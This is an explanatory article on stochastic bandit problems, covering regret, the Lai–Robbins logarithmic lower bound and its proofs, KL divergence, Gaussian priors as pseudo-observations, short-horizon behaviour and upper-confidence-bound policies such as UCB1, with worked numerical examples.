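# Logarithmic regret in stochastic bandits: UCB, Thompson sampling and the value of a learned prior

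## What is a bandit problem, and what does regret measure?

A stochastic bandit problem is a model of repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing the next arm based on past choices and rewards. An instance is a particular set of reward distributions, one for each arm.

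Each pull of an arm earns a reward, and pulling an arm is the only way to learn about it. A learner that keeps choosing the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) may miss a better one that started badly, but testing the other arms (exploration) means accepting lower rewards when those arms are worse.

Once early results favour one of two treatments, how many of the next patients should still get the other? William R. Thompson raised this question in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem a general form and illustrated it with two coins of unknown bias. A player chooses a coin for each of n tosses and wins $1 for every head. The aim is to maximise winnings, and the player never has to declare which coin is better. Robbins analysed a rule that stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails.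 In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents.

An ordinary slot machine is called a one-armed bandit, and the bandit problem is named after an imagined slot machine with several arms. Lai and Robbins (1985) used that picture in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* and called the learner's total expected shortfall its regret.

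### Regret as a count of wrong pulls

Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ⋆ for the largest of these means. The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a), which is zero for the best arm. Regret compares the learner's expected total with what the best arm would have paid in every round:

R(T) = T · μ⋆ − E[X(1) + … + X(T)]

where X(t) is the reward in round t. A short argument turns this into something easier to work with. First split the regret into rounds, so that round t contributes the expected value of μ⋆ − X(t). If the policy plays arm a in that round, the reward averages μ(a) whatever happened earlier, and the expected loss is exactly Δ(a). Every round belongs to exactly one arm, so the losses can be grouped by arm, and Δ(a) then appears once for each pull of a. With N(a) for the number of times the learner plays arm a in T rounds,

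R(T) = Σ Δ(a) · E[N(a)]

where the sum runs over all arms. The survey *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) lists this as the regret decomposition lemma. It holds for every policy, clever or not, and it reduces the study of regret to counting how often a policy plays each inferior arm. Luck drops out: a learner that plays a bad arm and happens to draw a high reward still incurs the gap. The learner also cannot compute its own regret while playing, because the gaps are precisely what it does not know.

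The running example has two arms with Gaussian rewards, both with standard deviation 1, and with means 0.5 and 0. The gap of the worse arm is 0.5, so regret is half the expected number of times the learner plays it. Over a horizon of T = 10,000 rounds, always playing the worse arm gives a regret of 5,000, and splitting the rounds evenly gives 2,500.

The noise in this example is twice the size of the gap, so a single reward from each arm is a poor guide to which is better. After one pull of each arm, the worse arm has the higher reward 36% of the time. It has the higher average 13% of the time after 10 pulls of each and 0.6% of the time after 50. A learner could therefore play each arm 50 times and then commit to the leader. The trial adds 25 to the regret, and the risk of committing to the wrong arm adds about 31, for a total of around 56, a small fraction of 2,500. That trial length suits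 a gap of 0.5, however. If the gap were 0.05, a trial of the same length would pick the wrong arm 40% of the time, so choosing the right length requires knowing the gap.

### Why the simplest rules lose in proportion to T

The greedy rule plays each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose there are two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and the better arm returns 0 on its first pull while the other returns 1. The worse arm's average will always stay above 0, so the greedy rule never plays the better arm again.

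The same thing can happen in the running example. The better arm's first reward falls below −1 with probability 0.067. The worse arm, whose mean is 0, has about an 80% chance of keeping its running average above −1 in every later round. If both events occur, the learner never returns to the better arm. Their joint probability is about 0.053, so this kind of bad start adds at least 0.053 × 0.5 × T to the expected regret, which is more than 260 at T = 10,000 and more than 2,600 at T = 100,000. Expected regret grows linearly because the probability of getting stuck does not shrink as the horizon grows.

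Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, give a general formula for the linear part of the regret when rewards are 0 or 1. It is T times the sum, over the worse arms, of each arm's gap times the probability of settling on that arm for good. They also point out that a linear term with a small enough slope can add little regret over the user's horizon. Their policies stay greedy but pad each arm's record with fictitious observations. Stronger padding makes a permanent mistake exponentially less likely but leads to more early rounds on inferior arms.

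*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes earlier proofs that the greedy rule still fails with substantial probability even when it starts with many real samples of each arm. The greedy rule can succeed when the arms' means are linked. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the example of two arms whose means add up to a known number, so pulling either one gives information about both.

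Forced exploration prevents the permanent mistake, but at a fixed rate it makes regret grow linearly with the horizon. Suppose the learner spends 10% of its rounds on an arm chosen at random and the rest on the current leader. Half of the random rounds go to the worse arm. Even if the learner chooses the better arm in all the other rounds, the regret in the running example is at least 0.05 × 0.5 × T, or 250 at T = 10,000. The regret keeps growing because the learner continues to explore at the same rate long after it has any use for the information.

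So the share of rounds spent exploring has to fall over time. Robbins showed that a prearranged schedule of increasingly rare forced pulls brings the average loss per round to zero for any two distributions with finite means. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that with bounded rewards, exploring at random in a share of rounds of order T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, keeps regret to order T^(2/3). They attribute the remaining waste to the rule's continued testing of every arm, including those the data have already ruled out. Lai and Robbins observed that the best schedule depends on the unknown distributions, so they used the data to set it. They proved that regret can then grow as slowly as a constant times log T, and that no policy that does well on every instance can achieve a smaller constant.

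### How much evidence one pull gives

How often a learner must play an inferior arm depends on how quickly its rewards expose it as inferior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that speed. Suppose an arm's rewards really come from a distribution P, and the rival hypothesis is a distribution Q. A single reward x changes the balance of evidence by log(p(x)/q(x)), the logarithm of how much more probable x is under P than under Q. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity when P is true:

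KL(P, Q) = E[log(p(X)/q(X))], with X drawn from P

After n independent rewards the accumulated evidence averages n times KL(P, Q). For two Gaussian distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same variance σ², the formula is

KL = (μ − μ′)² / (2σ²)

In the running example, the hypothesis that the worse arm is as good as the better one has a divergence of 0.5²/2 = 0.125 from the truth. Each pull of the worse arm therefore adds an average of 0.125, in natural logarithms, to the evidence against that hypothesis. Odds of a thousand to one correspond to 6.9 on this scale, or about 55 pulls, though the number varies a good deal between runs. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quarters the evidence per pull and quadruples the pulls needed, while each pull adds half as much regret. Other things equal, ruling out a slightly inferior arm thus incurs more total regret than ruling out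 a plainly bad one.

For rewards of 0 or 1 with success probabilities p and q, the formula is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The average information from a pull, measured by KL divergence, depends on more than the gap between the two means. It is 0.020 nats when the true rate is 0.5 and the rival hypothesis is 0.6. With the same gap but a true rate of 0.05 and a rival of 0.15, it is 0.051 nats, about two and a half times as much. Swapping the true rate and the rival in the second example raises it to 0.070 nats.

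### A prior as earlier observations

Past data or related problems may give a learner information about an instance before the first pull. A prior expresses this information as a probability distribution over instances. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed rewards to give the posterior, an updated distribution over instances.

With Gaussian rewards the update is simple. Let the noise variance be σ², and let the prior for an arm's mean be Gaussian with mean m and variance s². After N pulls the posterior is again Gaussian. In the version that Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, use, the arms have independent priors, and precisions (inverse variances) add up: the posterior precision is 1/s² + N/σ². Now define the prior strength as n0 = σ²/s², the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Multiplying through by σ² gives

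posterior mean = (n0 · m + sum of the N rewards) / (n0 + N)

posterior variance = σ² / (n0 + N)

Using the prior gives the same numbers as starting with no prior and seeing n0 rewards from the arm, averaging m, before the N real ones. However, n0 need not be a whole number.

In the running example the noise variance is 1, so a prior with standard deviation 0.5 counts for 4 observations and one with standard deviation 0.1 counts for 100. Suppose both priors are centred on 0.25 and the better arm's rewards average exactly 0.5. After 10 pulls, the posterior mean is 0.43 under the weaker prior and 0.27 under the stronger one. After 1,000 pulls, the means are 0.499 and 0.477. The prior's weight, n0, stays fixed while the data's weight grows with every pull, so even a strong prior eventually matters little on an arm that the learner plays often. On an arm that it rarely plays, the prior can outweigh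 the data for a long time.

Zhou and colleagues' padded averages are the counterpart for 0-1 rewards. They add α to an arm's successes and β to its pulls, which gives the posterior mean under a Beta prior, the standard prior for a success probability. This prior has strength β and mean α/β.

### Three kinds of regret

The regret formula above applies to one instance. Fixed-instance regret holds that instance's reward distributions constant while T grows. Worst-case regret is the policy's largest regret over all instances at a given horizon T, so the worst instance may differ for each T. Robbins already asked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss in the two-coin problem. Bayes regret averages the regret over instances drawn from a prior, so the gaps are random.

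The same policy can score quite differently on the three scales. With two Gaussian arms, means between 0 and 1, and T = 10,000, the even split has a regret of 2,500 on the running example. Its worst-case regret is 5,000, which occurs when the means are 1 and 0. If both means are drawn independently from a uniform distribution on that interval, the average gap is one third and the Bayes regret is about 1,667. All three grow in proportion to T for this policy, but for good policies regret grows as log T on a fixed instance, as √T in the worst case and, for many priors, as log² T on average.

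Bayes regret involves two priors, the distribution that generates the instances and the one the learner starts from. Atsidakou and colleagues follow the usual convention and assume that the learner's prior is calibrated, meaning it is identical to the distribution that generates the instances. A prior estimated from past data will match that distribution only approximately.

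## Why must every consistent policy lose at least a multiple of log T?

An arm that looks inferior may be the best arm if its rewards so far happened to be low. A learner that permanently abandons the best arm loses a fixed amount on average in every remaining round, so it must keep the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. This requires pulling the apparently inferior arm a number of times proportional to log T. If the arm really is inferior, each of those pulls adds to the expected regret the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's.

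In the running example, arm 1 has mean 0.5 and arm 2 has mean 0. Suppose a policy drops arm 2 for good if that arm's first 20 rewards average 0 or less. Dropping it is correct here, but the learner does not know which instance it faces. On another instance, arm 2 might have mean 0.6 and be the best arm. Its first 20 rewards would then average 0 or less with probability 0.0036, and in that case the policy would lose 0.1 in every later round. This adds about 3.6 to the expected regret at T = 10,000. With any fixed trial length, the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does for the greedy rule.

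The trial therefore has to lengthen with the horizon. If arm 2 has mean 0.6, the probability that n of its rewards look as though they came from an arm with mean 0 falls roughly as exp(−n · KL), where KL is the divergence from the distribution with mean 0 to the one with mean 0.6, which is 0.18. Setting this probability to 1/T gives n = log T / KL, or 51 pulls at T = 10,000 (log is natural throughout). Arm 2 would also be the best arm if its mean were only just above 0.5. In that case the divergence is close to 0.125, so ruling it out takes about 74 pulls. Each pull loses 0.5, so the regret is about 37.

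### The theorem and its conditions

A policy is consistent on a class of instances if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every instance in the class. Regret of order log T or log² T meets this condition, but regret of order √T does not. Lai and Robbins imposed the condition without naming it, and used "consistent" for the weaker condition that the average reward per round approaches μ⋆. Later authors use the word for the stronger condition, as Ren and Zhang (2024) do in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*.

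Write P(a) for the reward distribution of arm a and P⋆ for that of the best arm. The 1985 theorem is that, for every consistent policy and every instance whose arms are not all equally good,

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σ Δ(a) / KL(P(a), P⋆)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and the limit is for T growing without bound. The "lim inf" means that if c is any number below the right-hand side, the regret eventually exceeds c · log T and stays above it.

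Lai and Robbins assumed that all the arms' distributions come from one known family with a single unknown parameter, such as Gaussian distributions with a known variance, or coins with unknown success probabilities. They also needed three conditions on the family:

- The divergence from any member to one with a higher mean is positive and finite. Rewards then carry some evidence about which is the true distribution, but no finite number of them settles the matter.
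- That divergence changes only slightly when the higher mean moves up slightly.
- Every member has another member with a mean slightly above its own, so there is always room for an arm a little better than the current best.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. The inferior arm's true distribution comes first because the rewards are drawn from it. For the earlier success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, the formula gives 182 pulls of the inferior arm at T = 10,000, whereas the reverse order would give 131.

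For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², the right-hand side becomes the sum of 2σ²/Δ(a). This sum is 4 in the running example, so the lower bound is 4 log T, which is about 37 at T = 10,000 and 55 at T = 1,000,000. Each doubling of the horizon adds about 2.8. Narrower gaps raise the constant, which is 40 for a gap of 0.05.

Lai and Robbins proved a stronger statement about each inferior arm. For any small ε, the probability that a consistent policy pulls arm a fewer than (1 − ε) · log T / KL(P(a), P⋆) times tends to zero as T grows. The policy therefore makes at least this many pulls on almost every run, and cannot meet the bound by pulling the arm very often on a few runs and rarely on the rest.

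### The original proof

The proof compares the true instance, in which arm 2 is inferior and has distribution P, with an altered instance in which arm 2 is best. It also fixes a small number δ.

1. Replace P by a distribution Q whose mean is slightly above μ⋆, and leave every other arm alone. Choose Q so close to the boundary that KL(P, Q) is at most (1 + δ) times KL(P, P⋆). In the running example, Q could be Gaussian with mean 0.51, which gives a divergence of 0.130 instead of 0.125.

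2. Apply consistency to the altered instance. Arm 2 is now the only best arm, so the expected number of pulls of all other arms grows more slowly than T^p for every positive p. Pick a p smaller than δ. Call a run sparse if arm 2 receives fewer than (1 − δ) · log T / KL(P, Q) pulls. On a sparse run, nearly all T rounds go to the wrong arms. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, the probability of a sparse run on the altered instance shrinks faster than T^(p−1).

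3. Carry this over to the true instance. Let L be the log-likelihood ratio, the sum of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all rewards x from arm 2. Any particular history of choices and rewards is exp(L) times as probable on the true instance as on the altered one. Nothing else enters the ratio, because the other arms have the same distributions on both instances and the policy responds to the same history in the same way. Sparse runs with L at most (1 − p) · log T are therefore at most T^(1−p) times as probable on the true instance as on the altered one. Their true probability tends to zero, since the factor T^(1−p) is too small to offset the bound from the previous step.

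4. Deal with the sparse runs on which L is larger. On the true instance, L grows by KL(P, Q) per pull on average. After the few pulls of a sparse run, it should be no more than about (1 − δ) · log T. Since p is smaller than δ, a value above (1 − p) · log T exceeds that by a fixed proportion, and the law of large numbers makes the probability of such an excess vanish.

5. Put the two cases together. Sparse runs have vanishing probability on the true instance, so the expected number of pulls of arm 2 is eventually at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times log T / KL(P, P⋆), up to a factor that tends to 1. Since δ can be as small as one likes, the bound for arm 2 follows. Multiplying each inferior arm's bound by its gap and adding up gives the theorem.

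The proof uses consistency only in the second step, and only for instances where arm 2 is the unique best arm. In the running example, the learner makes 74 pulls of arm 2 because it must also do well on instances other than the one it faces.

### A shorter proof

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, replaced the sparse runs and the law of large numbers with a single inequality. Let the true and altered instances differ only in arm a, with distribution P on one and Q on the other. Let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that depends only on what the learner has seen by round T. Write E for expectations on the true instance and E′ for expectations on the altered one. Then for every policy and every T,

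E[N(a)] · KL(P, Q) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z])

where kl(p, q) is the divergence between two coins with success probabilities p and q.

The left-hand side is the total evidence in the learner's history that distinguishes the two instances. Each pull of arm a contributes KL(P, Q) on average and pulls of other arms contribute nothing, so the total is the expected number of pulls of arm a times KL(P, Q). The right-hand side measures how much the policy's behaviour, as summarised by Z, differs between the two instances. It cannot exceed the left-hand side, because processing the data cannot add evidence.

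Now take Z to be arm a's share of the rounds, N(a)/T. For a consistent policy, this share tends to 0 on the true instance, where arm a is inferior, and to 1 on the altered instance, where it is best. An elementary estimate gives

kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) · log(1/(1 − q)) − log 2

If q is the expected share on the altered instance, 1 − q is the expected share that goes to the wrong arms. For any positive α, consistency makes 1 − q smaller than T^(α−1) once T is large. Then log(1/(1 − q)) is at least (1 − α) · log T, while p tends to zero and log 2 stays fixed. Dividing by KL(P, Q) shows that, for large T, E[N(a)] is at least about (1 − α) · log T / KL(P, Q). Letting α shrink to zero and Q approach the boundary gives the Lai–Robbins bound again.

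This proof uses consistency on both instances. It is more general than the original because it needs no conditions on the family of distributions.

### Why the theorem needs consistency

A policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret in the running example, so no positive lower bound for that example can hold for every policy. The same policy loses 0.5 in every round if the two means are swapped. The theorem therefore has to exclude policies that succeed on one instance by ignoring others. Garivier and colleagues note that another type of lower bound avoids this restriction because its proof uses an instance chosen to be hard. Those bounds concern worst-case regret and don't determine the regret on a given easy instance.

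Weaker requirements on the policy give weaker bounds. If its regret may grow like √T on the altered instances, then 1 − q in the shorter proof can be of order T^(−1/2), and log(1/(1 − q)) is only half of log T. In the running example, the required pulls fall from 74 to 37 and the required regret from 37 to 18. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) studies such relaxed classes, in which regret need only stay below every power of T whose exponent exceeds a fixed α. When α exceeds 0.2, the class contains no optimal policy. Hannan consistency, an even weaker condition, corresponds to what Lai and Robbins called consistent.

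The theorem applies to any consistent policy, however the learner arrived at it, including one that starts from a prior. Even if the prior makes the altered instance very improbable, the constant in front of log T stays the same as long as the policy must also be consistent on that instance. The bound can fail if the learner knows something that rules out the altered instance, such as the exact mean of the best arm.

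If the learner begins with m stored rewards from arm 2, the evidence in its history is (m + E[N(2)]) · KL(P, Q), so the inequality requires m fewer new pulls. With 20 stored rewards, the approximate requirement at T = 10,000 falls from 74 to 54. If m stays fixed as T grows, the effect of this reduction on the ratio of regret to log T shrinks to zero. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) uses the classical bound as the baseline for its own lower bound, which applies when the learner has data from earlier policies.

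### Wider classes of reward distributions

Few applications fit a family with one unknown parameter. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended the theorem to distributions with several unknown parameters. They replaced KL(P(a), P⋆) with the smallest divergence from P(a) to any distribution in the class whose mean exceeds μ⋆:

K_inf(a) = inf { KL(P(a), Q) : Q in the class, mean of Q above μ⋆ }

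The lower bound becomes the sum of Δ(a)/K_inf(a), times log T. The proof is the same except that Q can now be any distribution in the class that would make arm a the best. The distribution with the smallest divergence is the hardest to rule out, so it determines the bound. In the Gaussian family with known variance, the infimum is the divergence to the best arm's distribution, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

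When rewards are Gaussian with an unknown variance, the smallest divergence is ½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²), because the rival hypothesis can combine a higher mean with a larger variance. In the running example, this lowers the divergence from 0.125 to 0.112 and raises the requirement at T = 10,000 from 74 pulls to 83. The relative increase is greater when the gap is large compared with the noise. With a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the requirement rises from about 5 pulls to 11.

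The constant multiplying log T also depends on the full shape of the reward distributions. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, used the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens 100K data as arms and drew rewards from their star ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. Treating each rating as a coin flip with the same mean gave a constant 3.1 times the one calculated from the full distributions. Star ratings vary less than coin flips with the same mean, so each one provides more evidence about the mean.

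If the class is too wide, the smallest divergence can be zero. For example, if the class includes every distribution with a finite mean, arm 2 in the running example can be changed to give a reward of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise behave as before. Its mean rises from 0 to about 1, which makes it the best arm, yet the divergence from the original distribution is only one millionth. A learner that played arm 2 in all 10,000 rounds would have a 1% chance of ever seeing the large reward. Making that reward rarer and larger brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes, so the regret of every consistent policy must grow faster than any multiple of log T. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) cites such results for overly large classes and derives its own faster-than-logarithmic bound for policies that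 rarely switch arms.

At the other extreme, the class may contain no distribution with a mean above μ⋆. The infimum is then infinite by convention, so the bound is zero. This happens, for instance, when rewards cannot exceed 1 and the best arm always gives a reward of 1.

All these versions assume that one arm's distribution can change while the others stay fixed. If the two means must add up to a known number, as in an example from the previous section, changing only arm 2's mean gives an instance outside the class. Lower bounds also exist for linked arms, but they are less explicit, according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017).

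### What happens at short horizons

The theorem describes a limit as T grows, so its formula is not a lower bound on the regret at a given T. Consistency alone cannot provide such a bound, because a policy can play arm 1 for the first million rounds regardless of the rewards and still be consistent if it then switches to a consistent policy.

The difference is easy to see when the gap between the arms is narrow. For two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and T = 10,000, the table below compares the formula's value with the regret from pulling each arm equally often.

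| Gap | 2 log T / gap | Regret of an even split | Length of the guaranteed linear phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 2,500 | 1 round |
| 0.05 | 368 | 250 | 100 rounds |
| 0.005 | 3,684 | 25 | 10,000 rounds |

For the two narrower gaps, a learner that ignores its data loses less than the formula predicts. At a gap of 0.005, playing the worse arm in all 10,000 rounds loses only 50. The intuition about error probabilities of 1/T no longer applies, because playing the worse of two nearly equal arms throughout loses less than finding out which is better.

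The last column comes from a theorem of Garivier and colleagues about the start of play. They consider policies that play the best arm at least T/K times on average, on every instance and at every T, which is no more than choosing at random would achieve. For such a policy,

E[N(a)] ≥ (T/K) · (1 − √(2T · K_inf(a)))

As long as T is at most 1/(8 · K_inf(a)), arm a therefore receives at least half the pulls it would get from uniformly random choice, and the regret grows in proportion to T. The proof uses the same inequality as before. Arm a is best on the altered instance, so its expected share of pulls there must be at least 1/K. If the evidence collected is too weak to distinguish the two instances, the policy must give arm a nearly the same share on the true instance.

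In the running example, the theorem guarantees linear growth for only one round, because a gap of 0.5 is easy to detect. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a policy based on the posterior, on two coins with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.49. For these coins, the theorem guarantees about 625 rounds of linear growth. In the simulation, the number of pulls of the worse coin stayed within the predicted range during the linear phase, which probably lasted longer than guaranteed.

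More arms prolong the linear phase. For policies that treat identical best arms alike and do no worse when the inferior arms deteriorate, Garivier and colleagues proved a second bound on the total pulls of all inferior arms. It applies to a period that grows with K. In an example with seven coins, whose success probabilities ran from 0.043 to 0.05, the first bound guaranteed linear growth for 231 rounds and the second for 1,619. A transition follows the linear phase, during which differences between the arms become visible. Logarithmic growth begins only after this transition, and applications with many arms may never reach it.

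A lower bound for a particular T needs a numerical guarantee of the policy's performance on other instances. In the running example, suppose a policy makes exactly 2 log T / Δ² wrong pulls on average on every pair of Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1. At T = 10,000 it plays arm 2 about 74 times. The shorter proof's inequality then shows that at least 12 pulls were necessary, using the most favourable altered instance, where arm 2's mean is about 0.72. An altered mean closer to 0.5 makes the divergence smaller, but the policy then makes more wrong pulls on the altered instance, which weakens the right-hand side. At T = 100 million, the same calculation shows that at least 59 of the 147 pulls were necessary.

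Garivier and colleagues worked out the general version of this argument for policies that pull each inferior arm at most C · log T / Δ² times in expectation, with the same constant C on every instance. When the smallest divergence varies smoothly with μ⋆, the expected number of pulls is at least log T / K_inf(a) minus a term of order log log T. For bounded rewards, Honda and Takemura had already found a policy whose upper bound contains a negative term of that order. The expected number of pulls under such a policy can therefore stay below the leading term by a growing amount, but the gap grows too slowly to affect the limit.

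The correction is large at ordinary horizons. For Gaussian rewards, Ren and Zhang derived an upper bound on the regret of a tuned policy that also contains a negative log log T term. In the running example at T = 10,000, this bound is about 24, apart from a remainder that vanishes as T grows, while the asymptotic formula gives 37.

Balsubramani's film data show the same effect. When ratings of at least four stars earned a reward of 1 and lower ratings earned 0, the policies that are optimal in the limit had 53% to 81% of the regret given by the asymptotic formula at T = 20,000. By putting these policies' own behaviour into the inequality, Balsubramani also proved that 16% to 37% of their pulls were necessary. Much of the shortfall arises because the proof reduces the whole history to one arm's share of the rounds, which discards evidence equal to 54% to 98% of the asymptotic requirement.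 At such horizons the asymptotic formula is too high and the provable bounds are probably too low, so the true minimum for consistent policies remains uncertain.

### What "optimal" means

A policy is asymptotically optimal on a class if, on every instance in it, R(T)/log T converges to the constant in the lower bound. Lai and Robbins called such a policy "asymptotically efficient", and *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits* (2015) gives both names. Before 1985, Reimnitz had constructed a rule for two coins with regret of order log T, but its constant was larger than the one in the lower bound, so it was not asymptotically optimal. Lai and Robbins built policies that attain the constant for several standard families, and both upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling can do so.

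Whether a policy is optimal depends on the class of reward distributions. On the star ratings, two policies that are optimal for coin flips had 1.5 to 2.4 times the regret that the formula gives for the actual rating distributions. Their regret still grew logarithmically, but they treated each rating as less informative than it was.

Adding a fixed amount of regret also doesn't change whether a policy meets the definition. An optimal policy for the running example remains optimal if we add 1,000 compulsory pulls of arm 2 at the start, even though they add 500 to the regret and 4 log T is only 110 at a trillion rounds. Similarly, a good prior that saves a fixed number of early pulls makes no difference in the limit, however much it matters over the horizon that the learner actually plays.

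## How does optimism reach the logarithmic limit?

An optimistic learner computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, which is the highest mean reward still plausible given that arm's data, and plays the arm with the highest bound. An arm's bound can be high because its rewards have been good or because the learner has seen few of them. In the first case, playing the arm yields good rewards, and in the second it supplies data that narrow the range of plausible means.

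Under the greedy rule, the learner may never correct an underestimate of the best arm, but it corrects an overestimate by playing the arm until its average comes down. Adding a margin to every average makes harmful underestimates rare but overestimates more common.

If every arm's upper bound is at or above its true mean, the best arm's bound is at least μ⋆. The learner plays the arm a with the highest bound, so that bound is also at least μ⋆. The loss in that round, μ⋆ − μ(a), is then at most the distance between arm a's bound and its true mean. The loss can be large only if arm a's interval is wide, and each pull of the arm narrows its interval.

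### The first upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds in 1985 to show that a policy could attain their lower limit on regret. In each round, the learner picks a leader, which is the arm with the highest average reward among those played in at least a fixed share of the rounds so far. The learner then considers one arm, taken in rotation, and plays it if its upper bound is at least the leader's average. Otherwise, the learner plays the leader.

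The bounds must meet two competing requirements. The probability that an arm's bound falls noticeably below its true mean has to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. An inferior arm's bound also has to drop below μ⋆ after about log t / KL pulls. For Gaussian rewards with known variance σ², Lai and Robbins showed that the following bound meets both, with N the number of pulls of the arm:

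average + σ · √(2 log t / N)

Later policies drop the leader and play the arm with the highest bound. In the running example, suppose that after 1,000 rounds the learner has 950 rewards from arm 1, averaging 0.5, and 50 from arm 2, averaging 0. The bounds are 0.62 and 0.53, so the learner plays arm 1. While it keeps playing arm 1, log t grows and arm 2's bound slowly rises. If the averages stay the same, the learner next plays arm 2 at about round 3,350.

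These turns become rarer over time. Once arm 1's bound has settled near 0.5, arm 2 gets another pull only when log t reaches 0.125 times the number of pulls arm 2 has already had. Log t must therefore rise by 0.125 for each further pull, which means the total number of rounds grows by 13% between pulls. As a result, the number of times arm 2 is pulled grows in proportion to log T. It reaches 74 at T = 10,000, the same number as in the lower bound.

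Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gave simpler rules for one-parameter exponential families, which include coin flips and Gaussian rewards with known variance. Lai proved these rules asymptotically optimal and found in simulations that they also did well at moderate horizons. The margin in Lai's index shrinks faster than in the formula above because its exploration allowance also falls as an arm's sample grows. Ren and Zhang later proved a finite-horizon regret bound for this index, with the Lai–Robbins constant in its leading term.

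### UCB1 and its guarantee

The best-known optimistic policy is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derived from an earlier index by Agrawal. It needs to know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. UCB1 plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the highest value of

average + √(2 log t / N)

Auer and colleagues proved that, at every horizon T,

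R(T) ≤ Σ 8 log T / Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ(a)

where both sums run over the inferior arms. Lai and Robbins had described only the limit as T grows. This guarantee applies to any number of rounds and any reward distributions on the interval.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by c or more is at most exp(−2Nc²). The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls short by c or more. With c = √(2 log t / N), the bound is t^(−4).

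Now suppose that UCB1 plays an inferior arm a in round t, and let c be that arm's current margin. At least one of the following must be true:

1. The best arm's bound is at or below μ⋆.
2. Arm a's average is too high by at least c.
3. Arm a's interval is still wide compared with the gap, in the sense that 2c is larger than Δ(a).

If all three were false, arm a's bound would be less than μ(a) + 2c, which would be at most μ⋆. The best arm's bound would be above μ⋆, so UCB1 would have played the best arm instead.

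The logarithm comes from the case where the interval is wide. The margin falls to half the gap after 8 log T / Δ(a)² pulls of the arm, so at most that many pulls, rounded up, can occur in this case.

The two estimation errors contribute only a constant. One complication is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample of fixed size, whereas the number of times UCB1 has played an arm depends on the rewards it has seen. Auer and colleagues therefore allowed for every possible pair of sample sizes, one for the best arm and one for arm a. In round t there are at most t² pairs, and each has an error probability of at most 2t^(−4), so the total is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds this comes to π²/3, or about 3.3 pulls. Hence

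E[N(a)] ≤ 8 log T / Δ(a)² + 1 + π²/3

and multiplying by the gaps gives the theorem.

The proof uses the assumption that rewards are bounded only to apply Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for unbounded Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 0.5. Halving the rewards in the running example gives that standard deviation and a gap of 0.25. At T = 10,000, the guarantee is then at most 1,183 pulls of arm 2. This is a regret of at most 592 on the original scale, compared with 37 from the Lai–Robbins formula.

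### Where the constant grows by a factor of 16

The leading term of the guarantee is exactly 16 times that of the lower bound. A factor of 4 comes from the policy and another factor of 4 from the proof.

UCB1's margin is wide enough for an error probability of t^(−4), although the intuition behind the lower bound requires only about 1/t. In *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013) write the margin as √(f(t)/(2N)). UCB1 uses f(t) = 4 log t, but a function slightly larger than log t is enough. Since the number of pulls is proportional to f, UCB1 explores about four times as much as necessary when T is large.

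The other factor arises because the proof allows arm a's average to be too high by the whole margin. After hundreds of pulls, the average is almost certainly much closer to the truth. If it were exactly right, the arm would not be chosen once its margin fell below the gap, but the proof requires the margin to fall below half the gap. Because the margin shrinks as 1/√N, halving it takes four times as many pulls.

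We can roughly separate the two effects by fixing both averages at their true values in the running example and finding the number of pulls of arm 2 at which the two bounds are equal at T = 10,000. With UCB1's margin, rescaled to the noise, arm 2 gets about 214 pulls, for a regret of 107. With Lai and Robbins' margin, it gets about 62. The calculation ignores noise, which would add some pulls, but it suggests that UCB1 performs much better than its guarantee and still explores far too much.

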